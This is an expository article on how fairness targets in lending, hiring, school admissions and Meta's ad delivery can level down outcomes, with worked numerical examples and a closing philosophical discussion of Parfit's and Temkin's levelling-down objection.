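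In Hartford, Connecticut, a desegregation ruling led to magnet schools that had to take at least 25% of their students from the suburbs. *Hartford magnet school challenge awaiting court go ahead* (Connecticut Public, 2018) reported that many children of colour from the city were on waiting lists while seats stayed empty. A judge had refused in 2017 to let the state fill such seats with more Black and Hispanic students from Hartford, because that would undermine the ruling (Rabe Thomas and Kara, *Judge*, 2017). Seven Hartford families sued, and according to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented them, the state ended the quota and opened the seats in January 2020.

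Hartford's rule limited the enrolment of the children whom the desegregation ruling was meant to help, so they lost places directly rather than through a chain of rejections like the one in Kojima's example. Whether anyone gained depends on how much the students already in those schools benefited from a more mixed intake.

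## How lenders, employers and platforms respond to an equality target

Unlike a school district with a fixed number of seats to fill, a lender, employer or advertising platform can decide how much to offer and how carefully to choose, and an equality target changes which of these choices are profitable. The group-blind lender in the lending example responded to strict parity by making no loans. A firm can also respond less drastically, by spending less on telling good applicants from bad ones or by passing the cost of equality on to its customers. Either response can leave every group with less.

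### When accuracy is a choice

Most research on fairness takes the trained model as given. Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, instead let the firm decide how accurate its model should be. The firm faces two equally large groups, which they call regular and protected. It gains from approving a good applicant, such as someone who will repay, and loses from approving a bad one. It chooses an effort s, which covers data, infrastructure and testing, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The model then gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1:

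- good applicants' scores are spread evenly between γs and 1
- bad applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 − γs

With no effort, the two ranges are identical and the score is useless. As effort, s, rises, the ranges move apart, and γ measures how quickly. Fu and colleagues assume that γ is higher for the regular group and that approving everyone in either group would lose money.

They compare two rules. Equal treatment, which they take to be current US law, requires the same cutoff for both groups. Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among good applicants in each group, which means a lower cutoff for the protected group because its good applicants are harder to recognise.

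Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay a loan and 100 who would default. The lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 1.25 from a default. Let γ be 1 for the regular group and 0.5 for the protected group, and let effort cost 121 · s / (1 − s), a form that Fu and colleagues also use. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Rule | Effort s | Regular repayers approved | Protected repayers approved | Protected defaulters approved | Cost of effort | Profit |
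|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 0.40 | 67 | 50 | 25 | 81 | 4.8 |
| Equal opportunity, same effort | 0.40 | 67 | 67 | 42 | 81 | 0.5 |
| Equal opportunity, new effort | 0.25 | 33 | 33 | 19 | 40 | 2.5 |

Under equal treatment, the lender sets its cutoff at 0.60, just above the highest score of any regular defaulter. It approves no regular defaulters in any of the three rows. Some protected defaulters score as high as 0.80, so 25 of them get loans.

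In the example, the lender responds to equal opportunity by halving its spending on accuracy, and both groups end up with fewer good loans. If its effort had stayed the same, the protected group would have caught up with the regular group, which would have lost nothing, but the lender's profit would have almost disappeared. The lender cuts its effort because accuracy earns it less under the rule. When extra accuracy lets it approve more regular repayers, it must also approve an equal share of protected repayers, along with the defaulters it can't tell apart from them. Fu and colleagues compare the rule to a tax on learning, and prove that effort and profit are never higher under equal opportunity than under equal treatment.

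The baseline here is equal treatment. With no rule, a lender at an effort of 0.40 would choose the most profitable cutoff for each group and approve only 25 protected repayers, half as many as under equal treatment.

### When the protected group gains and when it loses

Equal opportunity lowers the cutoff for the protected group, which raises its approvals, but it also reduces accuracy, which lowers them. Fu and colleagues prove that the group's approvals fall overall when its expected profit is low enough relative to its expected loss, a condition they call a risky market.

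In the example, equal opportunity reduces good loans to both groups when a default costs the lender more than about 1.11. If a default costs 1.10, equal treatment approves 93 regular repayers and 63 protected ones, while equal opportunity approves 66 of each. The protected group gains three good loans and the regular group loses 27.

Even the gain of three is doubtful, because about ten more protected defaulters also get loans. If defaulting harms a borrower more than about 0.3 times as much as repaying benefits one, the protected group is worse off on balance. Fu and colleagues prove that the share of approved protected applicants who are good is always lower under equal opportunity. If the number of good approvals also falls, the group's utility must fall, provided the loans were helping the group on balance before.

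Fu and colleagues also examine a wider class of rules, which require the range of accepted scores to be θ times as wide for the protected group as for the regular one. Equal treatment is the case where θ is 1. These rules can drive a firm out of the market. In the example, a lender under equal treatment stays in business until a default costs it 1.58, but with θ fixed at 1.2 it leaves at 1.41. When a default costs between 1.41 and 1.58, neither group gets loans under the 1.2 rule, though both would under equal treatment. Equal opportunity doesn't have this effect in the example, because the two cutoffs it requires converge as effort approaches zero, so the lender leaves at 1.58, as it does under equal treatment.

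### Which assumptions matter

The lender's behaviour is unrealistically simple because scores are spread evenly. Within the range where repayers and defaulters overlap, every score gives the same information about whether an applicant will repay, so the best cutoff is always at the end of a range. With bell-shaped scores, the lender would trade off repayers against defaulters more gradually, and the points at which its behaviour changes would move.

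The assumption that approving everyone loses money probably matters more. Under that assumption, a lender who knows nothing about the applicants approves nobody, so less accuracy means fewer loans. If the average applicant were profitable, a lender with no information would approve everybody. Reducing accuracy could then raise approvals in both groups, along with defaults. The result therefore fits markets where most applicants are too risky or where few can succeed better than it fits mainstream lending to reliable borrowers.

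Fu and colleagues also assume that the lender chooses a single effort s for both groups. They present their result as a reply to supporters of equal opportunity, who had argued that it would encourage firms to build better models. But if the lender can choose a separate effort for each group, the reply holds only for the regular group, where equal opportunity still lowers the return on accuracy. For the protected group, equal opportunity raises that return at any given level of effort, because better information is the only way to approve the required share of repayers with fewer defaulters. A lender that can buy better data on the protected group alone may therefore do so.

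The firm must also care about profit and be free to cut its spending. A public agency with a fixed budget for its model would stay in the second row of the table, where the protected group gains 17 good approvals and 17 bad ones. Fu and colleagues leave out firms prejudiced against the protected group, though they acknowledge that such prejudice is the main reason for anti-discrimination law.

Effort still falls in two variants of the model, one with perfect competition and one in which equal opportunity leads more of the protected group to become good applicants. The paper does not show that either group loses in these two cases. In a third variant, which has two periods and lets approving more people now improve accuracy later, the protected group again gets fewer approvals in risky markets.

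In the paper's data on 3,776 loan applications to Prosper, a crowdfunding platform, the best algorithm predicted repayment correctly for 73% of men and 65% of women. This supports the assumption that models are less accurate for some groups, but it isn't evidence that lenders spend less when a fairness rule applies to them.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithms discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics in choosing who saw housing ads. The parties settled within a week, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Without admitting liability, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta launched VRS for US housing ads in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to employment and credit ads that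 October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

VRS compares the people who see an ad with the people who were eligible to see it. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. For each ad,

variance = ½ Σ |group's share of eligible impressions − group's share of the ad's impressions|

where the sum runs over the groups, and a group's eligible share is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. If men make up 50% of the eligible share and receive 40% of an ad's impressions, the variance is 10%. For ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% by gender on 91.7% of ads, and by estimated race on 81.0%. This is a target with a tolerance, and it exempts some ads altogether.

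The measure depends only on shares, so a platform can satisfy it by showing an ad less often to every group. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that no term of the settlement prevents this. It adds that showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would also count as perfectly equal. The race target exempts 19% of ads, and Meta could use this exemption to leave out its largest campaigns. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions.

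Ads on Meta's platforms compete in an auction for each chance to appear, and VRS adjusts the advertiser's bid to make an ad more or less likely to win. Meta's engineers tested two versions for two weeks (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*). The version that only raised bids cut the share of ads above the 10% limit by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The version that also lowered bids, which withheld ads from the over-served group, cut it by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The published results don't include cost or the number of people reached.

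Imana and colleagues tried to measure both from outside the company. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once undeclared. Advertisers must declare real housing ads, so the auditors used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The auditors drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, and the auditors repeated each test on three pairs of audiences, making 36 pairs in all.

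VRS reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race. But the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. The system made impressions more expensive, so a fixed budget bought fewer of them.

Imana and colleagues broke the results down by group for the hair product ad, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women. With VRS on, men and women both saw less of the ad in all three pairs that measured gender, and Black and white users both saw less of it in one of the three pairs that measured race. In another race pair, one group saw much less of the ad without a matching gain for the other. This is strong levelling down in real ads, though in only a few pairs and for one product. Competition from other advertisers may also have differed between the audiences. Black users and women saw most of this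 ad without VRS, so "over-served" here doesn't mean socially advantaged.

Meta's voluntary extension appears to have changed much less. When the auditors declared the hair product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55–60% of its audience was Black, close to the 60–65% without VRS. When they declared it as a housing ad, the figure was 43–44%.

The official account of VRS is more favourable. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice called the agreement on targets "a pivotal step", and Austin, a Meta vice president, reported that an independent reviewer, Guidehouse, had confirmed compliance. That is consistent with the audit, which also found lower variance. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied and received no information about costs.

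Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, according to a U.S. Department of Justice letter to the court. Austin's page was last updated in December 2023, so it doesn't show whether VRS is still running.

### Regulating effort or volume instead

One objection to these findings is that a regulator could keep the equality target and forbid the firm to reduce its effort. The objection holds for the numbers in the loan example. Requiring the lender to keep effort at 0.40 would produce the second row of the table, where equal opportunity leaves the regular group no worse off, and the lender would still make a small profit.

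Holding the lender to the effort it had chosen under equal treatment succeeds only narrowly. If a default cost the lender 1.30 instead of 1.25, this requirement would leave it with a small loss, and it would do better to stop lending. The regulator would then have to pay a subsidy or relax the target. It would also need a way to check effort, which is harder to observe than approvals. Fu and colleagues, who say they aren't defending the current law, recommend reducing the gap in accuracy instead. If γ were the same for both groups, equal treatment and equal opportunity would require the same cutoffs, and the firm would have no reason to cut its effort.

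Volume is easier to regulate in advertising, because platforms already count impressions and the accounts they reach. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that VRS not reduce an ad's total impressions. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) lists avoiding levelling down among the minimum standards for a fair system and asks platforms to focus on the number of people reached. Counting people matters because a platform could meet a minimum number of impressions by showing the ad repeatedly to the same users. Meta could find out how many people an ad would have reached without VRS by keeping a comparison group, as it did in its own two-week test.

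A minimum volume doesn't determine who pays for balancing delivery. Imana and colleagues suggest changing how the auction sets prices so that the platform shares the cost with advertisers. They also tested a simpler way to balance delivery, which splits a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. The comparisons didn't include ordinary delivery, so splitting the budget may still reach fewer people than ordinary delivery would. It also requires knowing or estimating each user's group. Most advertisers can't do this, but Meta already estimates race to measure variance.

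## How applicants and populations change over time

An equality target affects applicants as well as firms. Repaying a loan makes the next one easier to get, and defaulting makes it harder. A worker who expects an easy promotion may not bother to train. Researchers who judge a fairness rule only by its immediate decisions can miss harms and benefits that appear when members of the same groups apply again.

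### How loans change credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model one round of lending and its effect on credit scores. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x). If repaying changes the score by c₊ and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative, a loan changes it on average by

Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) + c₋ · (1 − ρ(x))

People who don't get a loan keep their score. The average change for a whole group is

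Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x and τ(x) is the share of those people whom the bank approves. The group improves if Δμ is above zero, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is below zero. Liu and colleagues also compare Δμ with its value when the bank simply maximises profit. A group can fall short of that value and still improve.

The bank lends to the highest scores first, so each extra loan goes to a less reliable borrower. As the lending rate rises, the group's average score change, Δμ, therefore rises to a peak and then falls, often below zero. In an invented example, a disadvantaged group is split into five equal parts, whose members have a 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of repaying, respectively. Repaying adds 75 points to a borrower's score, and defaulting subtracts 150. The bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default,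 so it expects to profit only from borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying.

| Share of the group who get loans | Average change in score | What this means for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | The bank's choice with no rule |
| 40% | +12 | The best rate for the group |
| 50% | +10.5 | As good as with no rule |
| 60% | +9 | Improvement, but less than with no rule |
| 75% | 0 | Stagnation |
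| 80% | −3 | Decline |

Some extra lending helps this group because borrowers gain on average when their chance of repaying is above two-thirds, while the bank requires 80%. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's threshold is always the higher of the two, since it risks the whole loan to earn the interest. Under this assumption, they prove that a profit-maximising bank never causes a decline.

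The effect of demographic parity depends on the sizes of the groups. Suppose that 80% of the advantaged group have a 95% chance of repaying and the rest have a 50% chance. With no rule, the bank lends to those 80%, and the group's average score rises by 51 points. Under strict parity, the bank chooses the most profitable common rate:

| Disadvantaged group's share of applicants | Common lending rate | Change for disadvantaged group | Change for advantaged group |
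|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 20% | +10.5 | +12.75 |
| 43% to 60% | 40% | +12 | +25.5 |
| 27% to 43% | 60% | +9 | +38.25 |
| Below 27% | 80% | −3 | +51 |

When the disadvantaged group is small, bad loans to its members cost the bank little, so the bank meets the target by lending more to them, and the group's scores fall. When the group makes up between 27% and 43% of applicants, both groups gain less than they would with no rule, which is strong levelling down.

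Liu and colleagues tested the model with the same point values on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, setting the population at 18% Black and 82% white. Demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. At the higher ratio, the bank needed a repayment chance of about 91%, so it probably did not lend far enough down the scale to lower that average. Equal opportunity caused no decline in either case.

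But equal opportunity isn't always safer. Liu and colleagues found other settings where it causes a decline and demographic parity causes an improvement. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group, as in the example with 84 applicants per group.

Both rules look better if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. It then refuses many people who would repay, so more of the extra loans go to borrowers who benefit. The model may also understate the value of lending because it leaves out any harm from a refusal.

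Liu and colleagues suggest that the bank instead choose the lending rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. This rule ignores the gap between groups. In the example, the rate would be 40%, if the bank could afford it. The bank would need a reliable forecast of how loans affect borrowers, which is much harder to get than a count of approvals.

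### When extra lending pays off later

Lending to slightly riskier applicants can also benefit the lender, if those applicants repay and return as better customers. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* examines when this happens. It compares lending rules that give different weights to fairness, from 0 (only the lender's loss counts) to 1 (only fairness counts), and evaluates each rule on the population after one round of lending. An egalitarian fairness target minimises the gap in rejection rates between groups, while a Rawlsian target minimises the higher of the two rates.

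The result depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point. Approving one of them costs the lender almost nothing today. If the applicant repays and becomes more likely to repay the next loan, the lender profits later. If the applicant defaults, the lender can refuse the next application. A small amount of extra lending therefore earns the lender more over time whenever repayment makes borrowers more reliable. Under a Rawlsian target, a higher weight on fairness can then benefit both the lender and the worse-off group, by the paper's measures.

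Unlike a Rawlsian target, an egalitarian one can lead the lender to turn away people in the advantaged group, some of whom would have become better customers. It therefore has to meet two more conditions: the lender's later gain from the disadvantaged group must exceed its later loss from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

The paper simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit data in which 12% of people were Black. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Under the Rawlsian target, fairness weights up to about 0.2 reduced the lender's later losses. Under the egalitarian target, the minimum score for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight approached 0.4, and the lender did best with no weight on fairness.

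The case for extra lending was stronger when repayment raised scores more. When repayment raised a score by 37.5 points, every weight below about 0.09 was a poor choice, because a higher weight did at least as well on both goals and better on one. The cutoff rose to about 0.19 for a gain of 75 points and about 0.27 for a gain of 150. At those cutoffs, the minimum score for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 620, 580 and 550 respectively.

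These results don't show that the extra borrowers benefited, because the paper measures fairness by rejections. The simulations also took 50 points off an applicant's score for a rejection, added 75 for repaying a loan and took off 150 for defaulting. Under these rules, a loan leaves applicants with a better score on average than a rejection if their chance of repaying is above 44%. If a rejection didn't lower their score, that chance would have to be above 67%.

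A lender that cares about accuracy instead of profit can gain from harming applicants. In an extreme simulation, scores could fall after a default but never rise. Giving more weight to fairness made Black applicants less likely to repay in future, yet the lender's later accuracy improved because more of its refusals were correct after borrowers had defaulted.

### Equality through under-acceptance or over-acceptance

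Over many rounds, a parity rule can make groups equally qualified by pulling one group down or by pulling the other up. In the model of Mouzannar and colleagues, the institution equalises selection rates either by turning away qualified members of the advantaged group (under-acceptance) or by taking in unqualified members of the disadvantaged group (over-acceptance). The qualified share of each group, π, then changes from one round to the next:

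πₜ₊₁ = πₜ · f₁ + (1 − πₜ) · f₀

Here f₁ is the rate at which qualified people stay qualified, and f₀ is the rate at which unqualified people become qualified. Both rates depend on how many qualified and unqualified members of the group the institution selected in the last round. In college admissions, the change happens between one year's applicants and the next. The two groups respond the same way, so they differ only in their starting points and in how the institution treats them.

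Suppose that with no policy, a group that starts above 50% qualified drifts up to 80%, and a group that starts below 50% drifts down to 20%. The advantaged group starts at 60% and the disadvantaged group at 40%.

| Policy | Advantaged group ends at | Disadvantaged group ends at |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 20% |
| Parity by under-acceptance | 20% | 20% |
| Parity by over-acceptance, if equality is reached | 80% | 80% |

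Under-acceptance doesn't change how the institution treats the disadvantaged group, which still drifts down to 20%. The advantaged group now has the same low selection rate, responds in the same way and also ends up at 20%. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that under-acceptance leads to equality from almost any starting point, provided that qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become qualified. This is weak levelling down, because the disadvantaged group ends up where it would have been with no policy.

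Over-acceptance leaves the advantaged group on its original path to 80%. If the disadvantaged group catches up, only that group gains compared with no policy, but nobody else becomes less qualified. Mouzannar and colleagues describe this as improving all groups, which is true compared with under-acceptance. The institution can gain too, because its later applicants are better qualified.

But over-acceptance doesn't guarantee equality. If people stop trying to qualify because the institution also selects the unqualified, the disadvantaged group could end up below 20%. The institution in this model also ignores the future when choosing how to comply, so it under-accepts when unqualified recruits would hurt it too much today, even if over-acceptance would have brought both groups to 80%.

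### Lower standards and the incentive to train

Economists had already studied why people might stop trying. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models employers deciding which workers to promote. Workers first choose whether to pay for training that would qualify them. Employers see each worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker trained.

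The two groups are equally able, but employers' beliefs can leave one group less qualified. If employers expect few members of a group to be qualified, they demand stronger test results from that group. Training then benefits its members less, so fewer of them train, and the employers' expectation comes true. No single employer can break this pattern, because workers don't know which employer they will meet.

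The numbers in the next example are invented, but the test resembles one that Coate and Loury use. Half of qualified workers pass it and half get an unclear result. Of unqualified workers, 60% fail and 40% get an unclear result. A promotion is worth 1 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of a group who train therefore equals the amount by which training raises the chance of promotion. Employers gain 3 from promoting a qualified worker and lose 4 from promoting an unqualified one, and 90% of workers belong to the advantaged group. Several outcomes can then sustain themselves:

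| Outcome | Advantaged group: qualified | Advantaged group: promoted | Disadvantaged group: qualified | Disadvantaged group: promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy, with a stereotype | 60% | 76% | 50% | 25% |
| Parity, stereotype gone | 60% | 76% | 60% | 76% |
| Parity, lower standard for one group | 60% | 76% | 40% | 76% |
| Parity, strict standard for both | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Without a policy, employers promote advantaged workers unless they fail the test, but promote disadvantaged workers only if they pass. Demographic parity can end the stereotype. Employers may then use the lenient standard for both groups, and would keep using it if the government later removed the rule.

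Employers can also comply by promoting a third of the disadvantaged workers who fail. A qualified worker in that group is then certain of promotion, and an unqualified one has a 60% chance. Training raises a worker's chance by only 40 points, so 40% of the group train, fewer than with no policy. Coate and Loury call employers who do this "patronizing". The employers' belief that the group is less qualified is still correct, and the gap between the groups has widened.

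The disadvantaged workers are nevertheless better off than they were with no policy. They get three times as many promotions and spend less on training. Employers bear the loss, and they would return to the strict standard if the government removed the rule, so the workers' gains last only while it is in force. Coate and Loury count this outcome as a failure because they were asking whether a temporary policy could bring permanent gains.

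In the last row, employers use the strict standard for everyone, so advantaged workers lose and disadvantaged workers gain nothing. Coate and Loury note that a policy can eliminate a stereotype by worsening employers' opinion of the advantaged group, and that both groups may end up worse off.

They also show that parity rules out unequal beliefs if raising the standard always lowers the total share of workers promoted, even after workers change how much they train. Equal promotion rates then require equal standards, and equal standards lead equal shares of both groups to train. As a rough guide, the condition holds if the test reveals little about who trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is strongest.

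Coate and Loury expect that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018), firms received a subsidy for hiring from a group that faced discrimination. Subsidies of different sizes and durations practically eliminated the discrimination. Firms can refuse a subsidy, though, so this isn't direct evidence about parity rules. Loury later argued that racial preferences can damage incentives and their beneficiaries' reputations, but that some affirmative action is still necessary. He proposed a "developmental" kind that focuses on building competitive skills.

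### Equal consequences and lower compliance

Punishments and rewards affect behaviour too. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study an authority that tries to identify who complies with a rule, such as paying tax. Complying costs each person some amount c, which is negative for people who prefer to comply anyway. A favourable decision is worth r more than an unfavourable one. Penn and Patty call r the stakes. A person complies if

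c ≤ r · (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the chances of a favourable decision for people who comply and people who don't.

Penn and Patty consider four requirements:

- equalised odds, meaning that TPR and FPR are the same in both groups
- predictive parity, meaning that the same share of people with favourable decisions complied in each group
- equal stakes, meaning that r is the same in both groups
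- aligned incentives, meaning that the system doesn't reduce compliance in either group below its level without incentives.

If compliance rates are fixed and differ between groups, a useful but imperfect classifier can't satisfy the first two. But if people respond to incentives, the authority can satisfy both by making the groups comply at the same rate. With equal stakes, it has to find one cutoff for c that produces the same compliance rate in both groups.

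In the example of levelling down, costs follow a normal distribution in each group. One group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. Without incentives, 50% of the first group and 84% of the second comply. The two rates are equal only at a cutoff of −2, which requires negative stakes, so the authority must penalise compliance. Compliance then falls to 16% in both groups. The system satisfies every requirement except aligned incentives.

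If the second group's mean cost is +1 instead of −1, the same method helps. Without incentives, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply, and the two rates are equal at a cutoff of +2. Positive stakes then raise compliance to 84% in both groups and satisfy all four requirements. Penn and Patty prove that this is possible exactly when the groups' compliance rates are equal at some cutoff of zero or above.

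No sensible tax authority would reward evasion to satisfy a fairness definition, but the example shows that requirements that each sound reasonable can cause harm when combined. Dropping the requirement of equal stakes would avoid the harm. The authority could offer no incentive to the group that already complies at 84%, and offer the other group enough to raise its rate from 50% to 84%. The same decision would then have different consequences for the two groups, which may be unlawful or seem unfair.

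### The mismatch debate

In education, the "mismatch hypothesis" holds that over-acceptance through affirmative action harms some students by placing them at colleges they are poorly prepared for, and that they would do better at less selective ones. Mouzannar and colleagues argue that either the hypothesis or its critics can be right, depending on whether over-acceptance leads the groups to equality.

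Proposition 209 ended race-based affirmative action at California's public universities in 1998. If mismatch was harming minority students, they should have done better after the ban.

*Affirmative action and university fit* reports that minority graduation rates in the University of California system rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. It attributes 18% of the rise, about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. Matching mattered most for the least-prepared students. Most of the rise had other causes, so even this evidence suggests only a modest mismatch effect.

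Bleemer (2022), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, linked everyone who applied to the university between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages, and judged the ban less favourably. After the ban, minority applicants moved to lower-quality colleges, and fewer earned degrees, both overall and in science and technical subjects. Bleemer found that the decline was especially large among less academically qualified applicants, who should have benefited most from the ban under the mismatch hypothesis.

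The two findings can both be true because a university's graduation rate covers only the students it enrols, while the share of applicants who get a degree also includes those who graduate elsewhere. Suppose that before a ban, a university enrols 60 of 100 minority applicants and 42 of them graduate, while 20 of the other 40 graduate elsewhere. After the ban, it enrols only the strongest 40, of whom 30 graduate, and 28 of the other 60 graduate elsewhere. The university's graduation rate for minority students rises from 70% to 75%, but the number of minority applicants who get a degree falls from 62 to 58.

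Degrees among all applicants are the better measure of whether the policy helped the people it was for, so Bleemer's results count for more here. They may understate the ban's effect, because the ban also discouraged thousands of qualified minority students from applying. Bleemer estimates that affirmative action's net benefit to minority applicants was larger than its net harm to the white and Asian applicants who narrowly missed a place.

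This is good evidence that the preferences California used before 1998 did not harm minority applicants on average. It is weaker evidence about strict parity, because the ban ended racial preferences, not a rule requiring equal admission rates. Equalising those rates could have meant admitting students with much weaker preparation, who might benefit less from a place or even be harmed by it, just as borrowers who are likely to default benefit less from a loan or are harmed by it.

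## Whether equality is worth having when nobody gains

In several of the lending, hiring and screening examples, a gap between two groups closes but neither group is better off. Many people think such equality is worthless, but some philosophers think it still has some value. This disagreement matters for Hu and Chen's theorem, which counts against always tightening a fairness target only if a planner should prefer whatever everyone prefers.

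### The levelling-down objection

In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two reasons for wanting people to be equally well off. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality for another reason, such as a right to a fair share, and don't think inequality by itself makes the world worse.

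Parfit's "Levelling Down Objection" applies to the telic view. It can be set out like this:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it makes things better in at least one respect, however it happens.
2. Levelling down removes inequality and is better for nobody.
3. Nothing can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody.
4. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Suppose half the world's people can see and half are blind. On the telic view, a disaster that blinded the sighted half would be good in one respect, although it would do nothing for those who were already blind. Many people find this impossible to believe. Parfit stresses that the objection has to show that the resulting equality would not be good in any respect. Saying that it would be wrong to blind people isn't enough, because egalitarians agree.

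In the lending example, group A has a utility of 0.50 and group B has 0.30 with no rule. An equal-utility target brings both to 0.30 if the lender may use group membership, and to zero if it may not. Someone who cared only about equality would have no reason to prefer 0.30 each to zero each. As Parfit points out, to prefer 0.30 they would also have to value people being better off.

The deontic view can avoid the objection. Parfit suggests that people who are worse off through no fault of their own might have a claim to be raised to others' level, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs. This fits automated decisions quite well, since a lender or hospital, unlike nature, is responsible for how it treats people. But some deontic views still permit levelling down. If fairness only requires that a benefit given to some be given to all, an institution can comply by giving it to nobody.

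Giving up the telic view also has a drawback. Parfit imagines a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed. Half the people are at a level of 100, half are at 200, and neither half knows about the other. Some people think it would be better if everyone were at 140. A deontic egalitarian can't say so on grounds of equality, because nobody has treated anyone unfairly.

### Equality as one value among several

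Most egalitarians reply that they also care about things other than equality. On this pluralist view, blinding the sighted would make the world better in one way but much worse overall. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is, but he doesn't think anyone should be blinded. He adds that pursuing justice, freedom or utility alone would also have terrible implications. Maximising utility, for example, could require torturing an innocent person to give enough other people a tiny benefit.

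Pluralists disagree about how much weight to give equality. Parfit calls them "Strong Egalitarians" if they think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when the outcome is worse for nobody, and "Moderates" if they think the benefits always outweigh the inequality in such cases.

Parfit shows that equality can still make a difference under the moderate position. If everyone starts at 100 and half of them rise to 101, 110 or 200, the inequality grows, but so does the benefit, so a moderate can consistently prefer each outcome to the starting point. But if half rise to 200 and the other half fall to 70, a moderate can object, even though the gains are more than three times the losses. Equality therefore affects decisions when somebody gains from it, but never justifies an outcome that is worse for some and better for none.

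Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a possible exception that has some bearing on fairness metrics. If a very small number of people become much better off, the total benefit is small, but the inequality may be large on a measure that compares everyone with the best-off person. Measures of the gap between groups are similar. If 1% of applicants belong to a group with an approval rate of 90% and the rest have a rate of 50%, the gap is 40 percentage points, although bringing the small group down to 50% would take approval away from only 0.4% of applicants. A designer who uses the gap to measure how bad the inequality is could easily overrate the case for levelling down. The inequality would be much smaller on the measures Parfit prefers, which compare people with the average or with everyone better off than they are.

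Many subjects in the experiment that Liang and colleagues cite would accept less for everybody for the sake of equality, so strong egalitarians may not be unusual. But some of these subjects may have been thinking of envy or respect, in which case they expected equality to benefit people.

Moderates still face the original objection. Parfit (2012) argues that we should judge a moral theory by what it implies is good or bad, and not only by its overall verdicts. If there is nothing good about blinding the sighted, a theory that implies there is something good about it is mistaken, even if it also implies that the act is much worse on balance. Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, asks supporters of the objection to explain what "better in a respect" means. If it only means that there is more of something a person values, then anyone who values equality must accept that levelling down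 is better in a respect, and accepting this is not absurd.

### Whether an outcome can be better if it is better for nobody

Temkin attacks the third premise, which he calls "the Slogan". He thinks it gives the objection much of its force, and that without it, opponents of equality are only insisting that they don't share the egalitarian's values.

Temkin's main counterexample, which is about what people deserve, compares two afterlives. In the first, saints do well and mass murderers do badly. In the second, everyone does better than in the first, but the murderers do better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, but Temkin thinks it is worse in one respect, because it is unjust, and also worse overall. Anyone who agrees must reject the Slogan.

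The economist and philosopher John Broome replied that the injustice is bad for the saints, so the second afterlife is worse for somebody in one respect. Temkin asks us to suppose that the saints live in a separate heaven and know nothing about the murderers, which makes it hard to see how the saints' lives are any worse. He also describes a version with no saints, in which murderers enjoy a reward fit for saints. If that is unjust, it can hardly be because it is bad for the murderers.

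People who don't believe in retribution may find this comparison unconvincing. Parfit doesn't believe in it either, but he thinks the comparison still helps egalitarians. He rejects retribution because he doubts that people have the kind of free will it requires, not because it benefits nobody. If benefiting nobody is not a sufficient objection to retribution, it may not be a sufficient objection to equality either.

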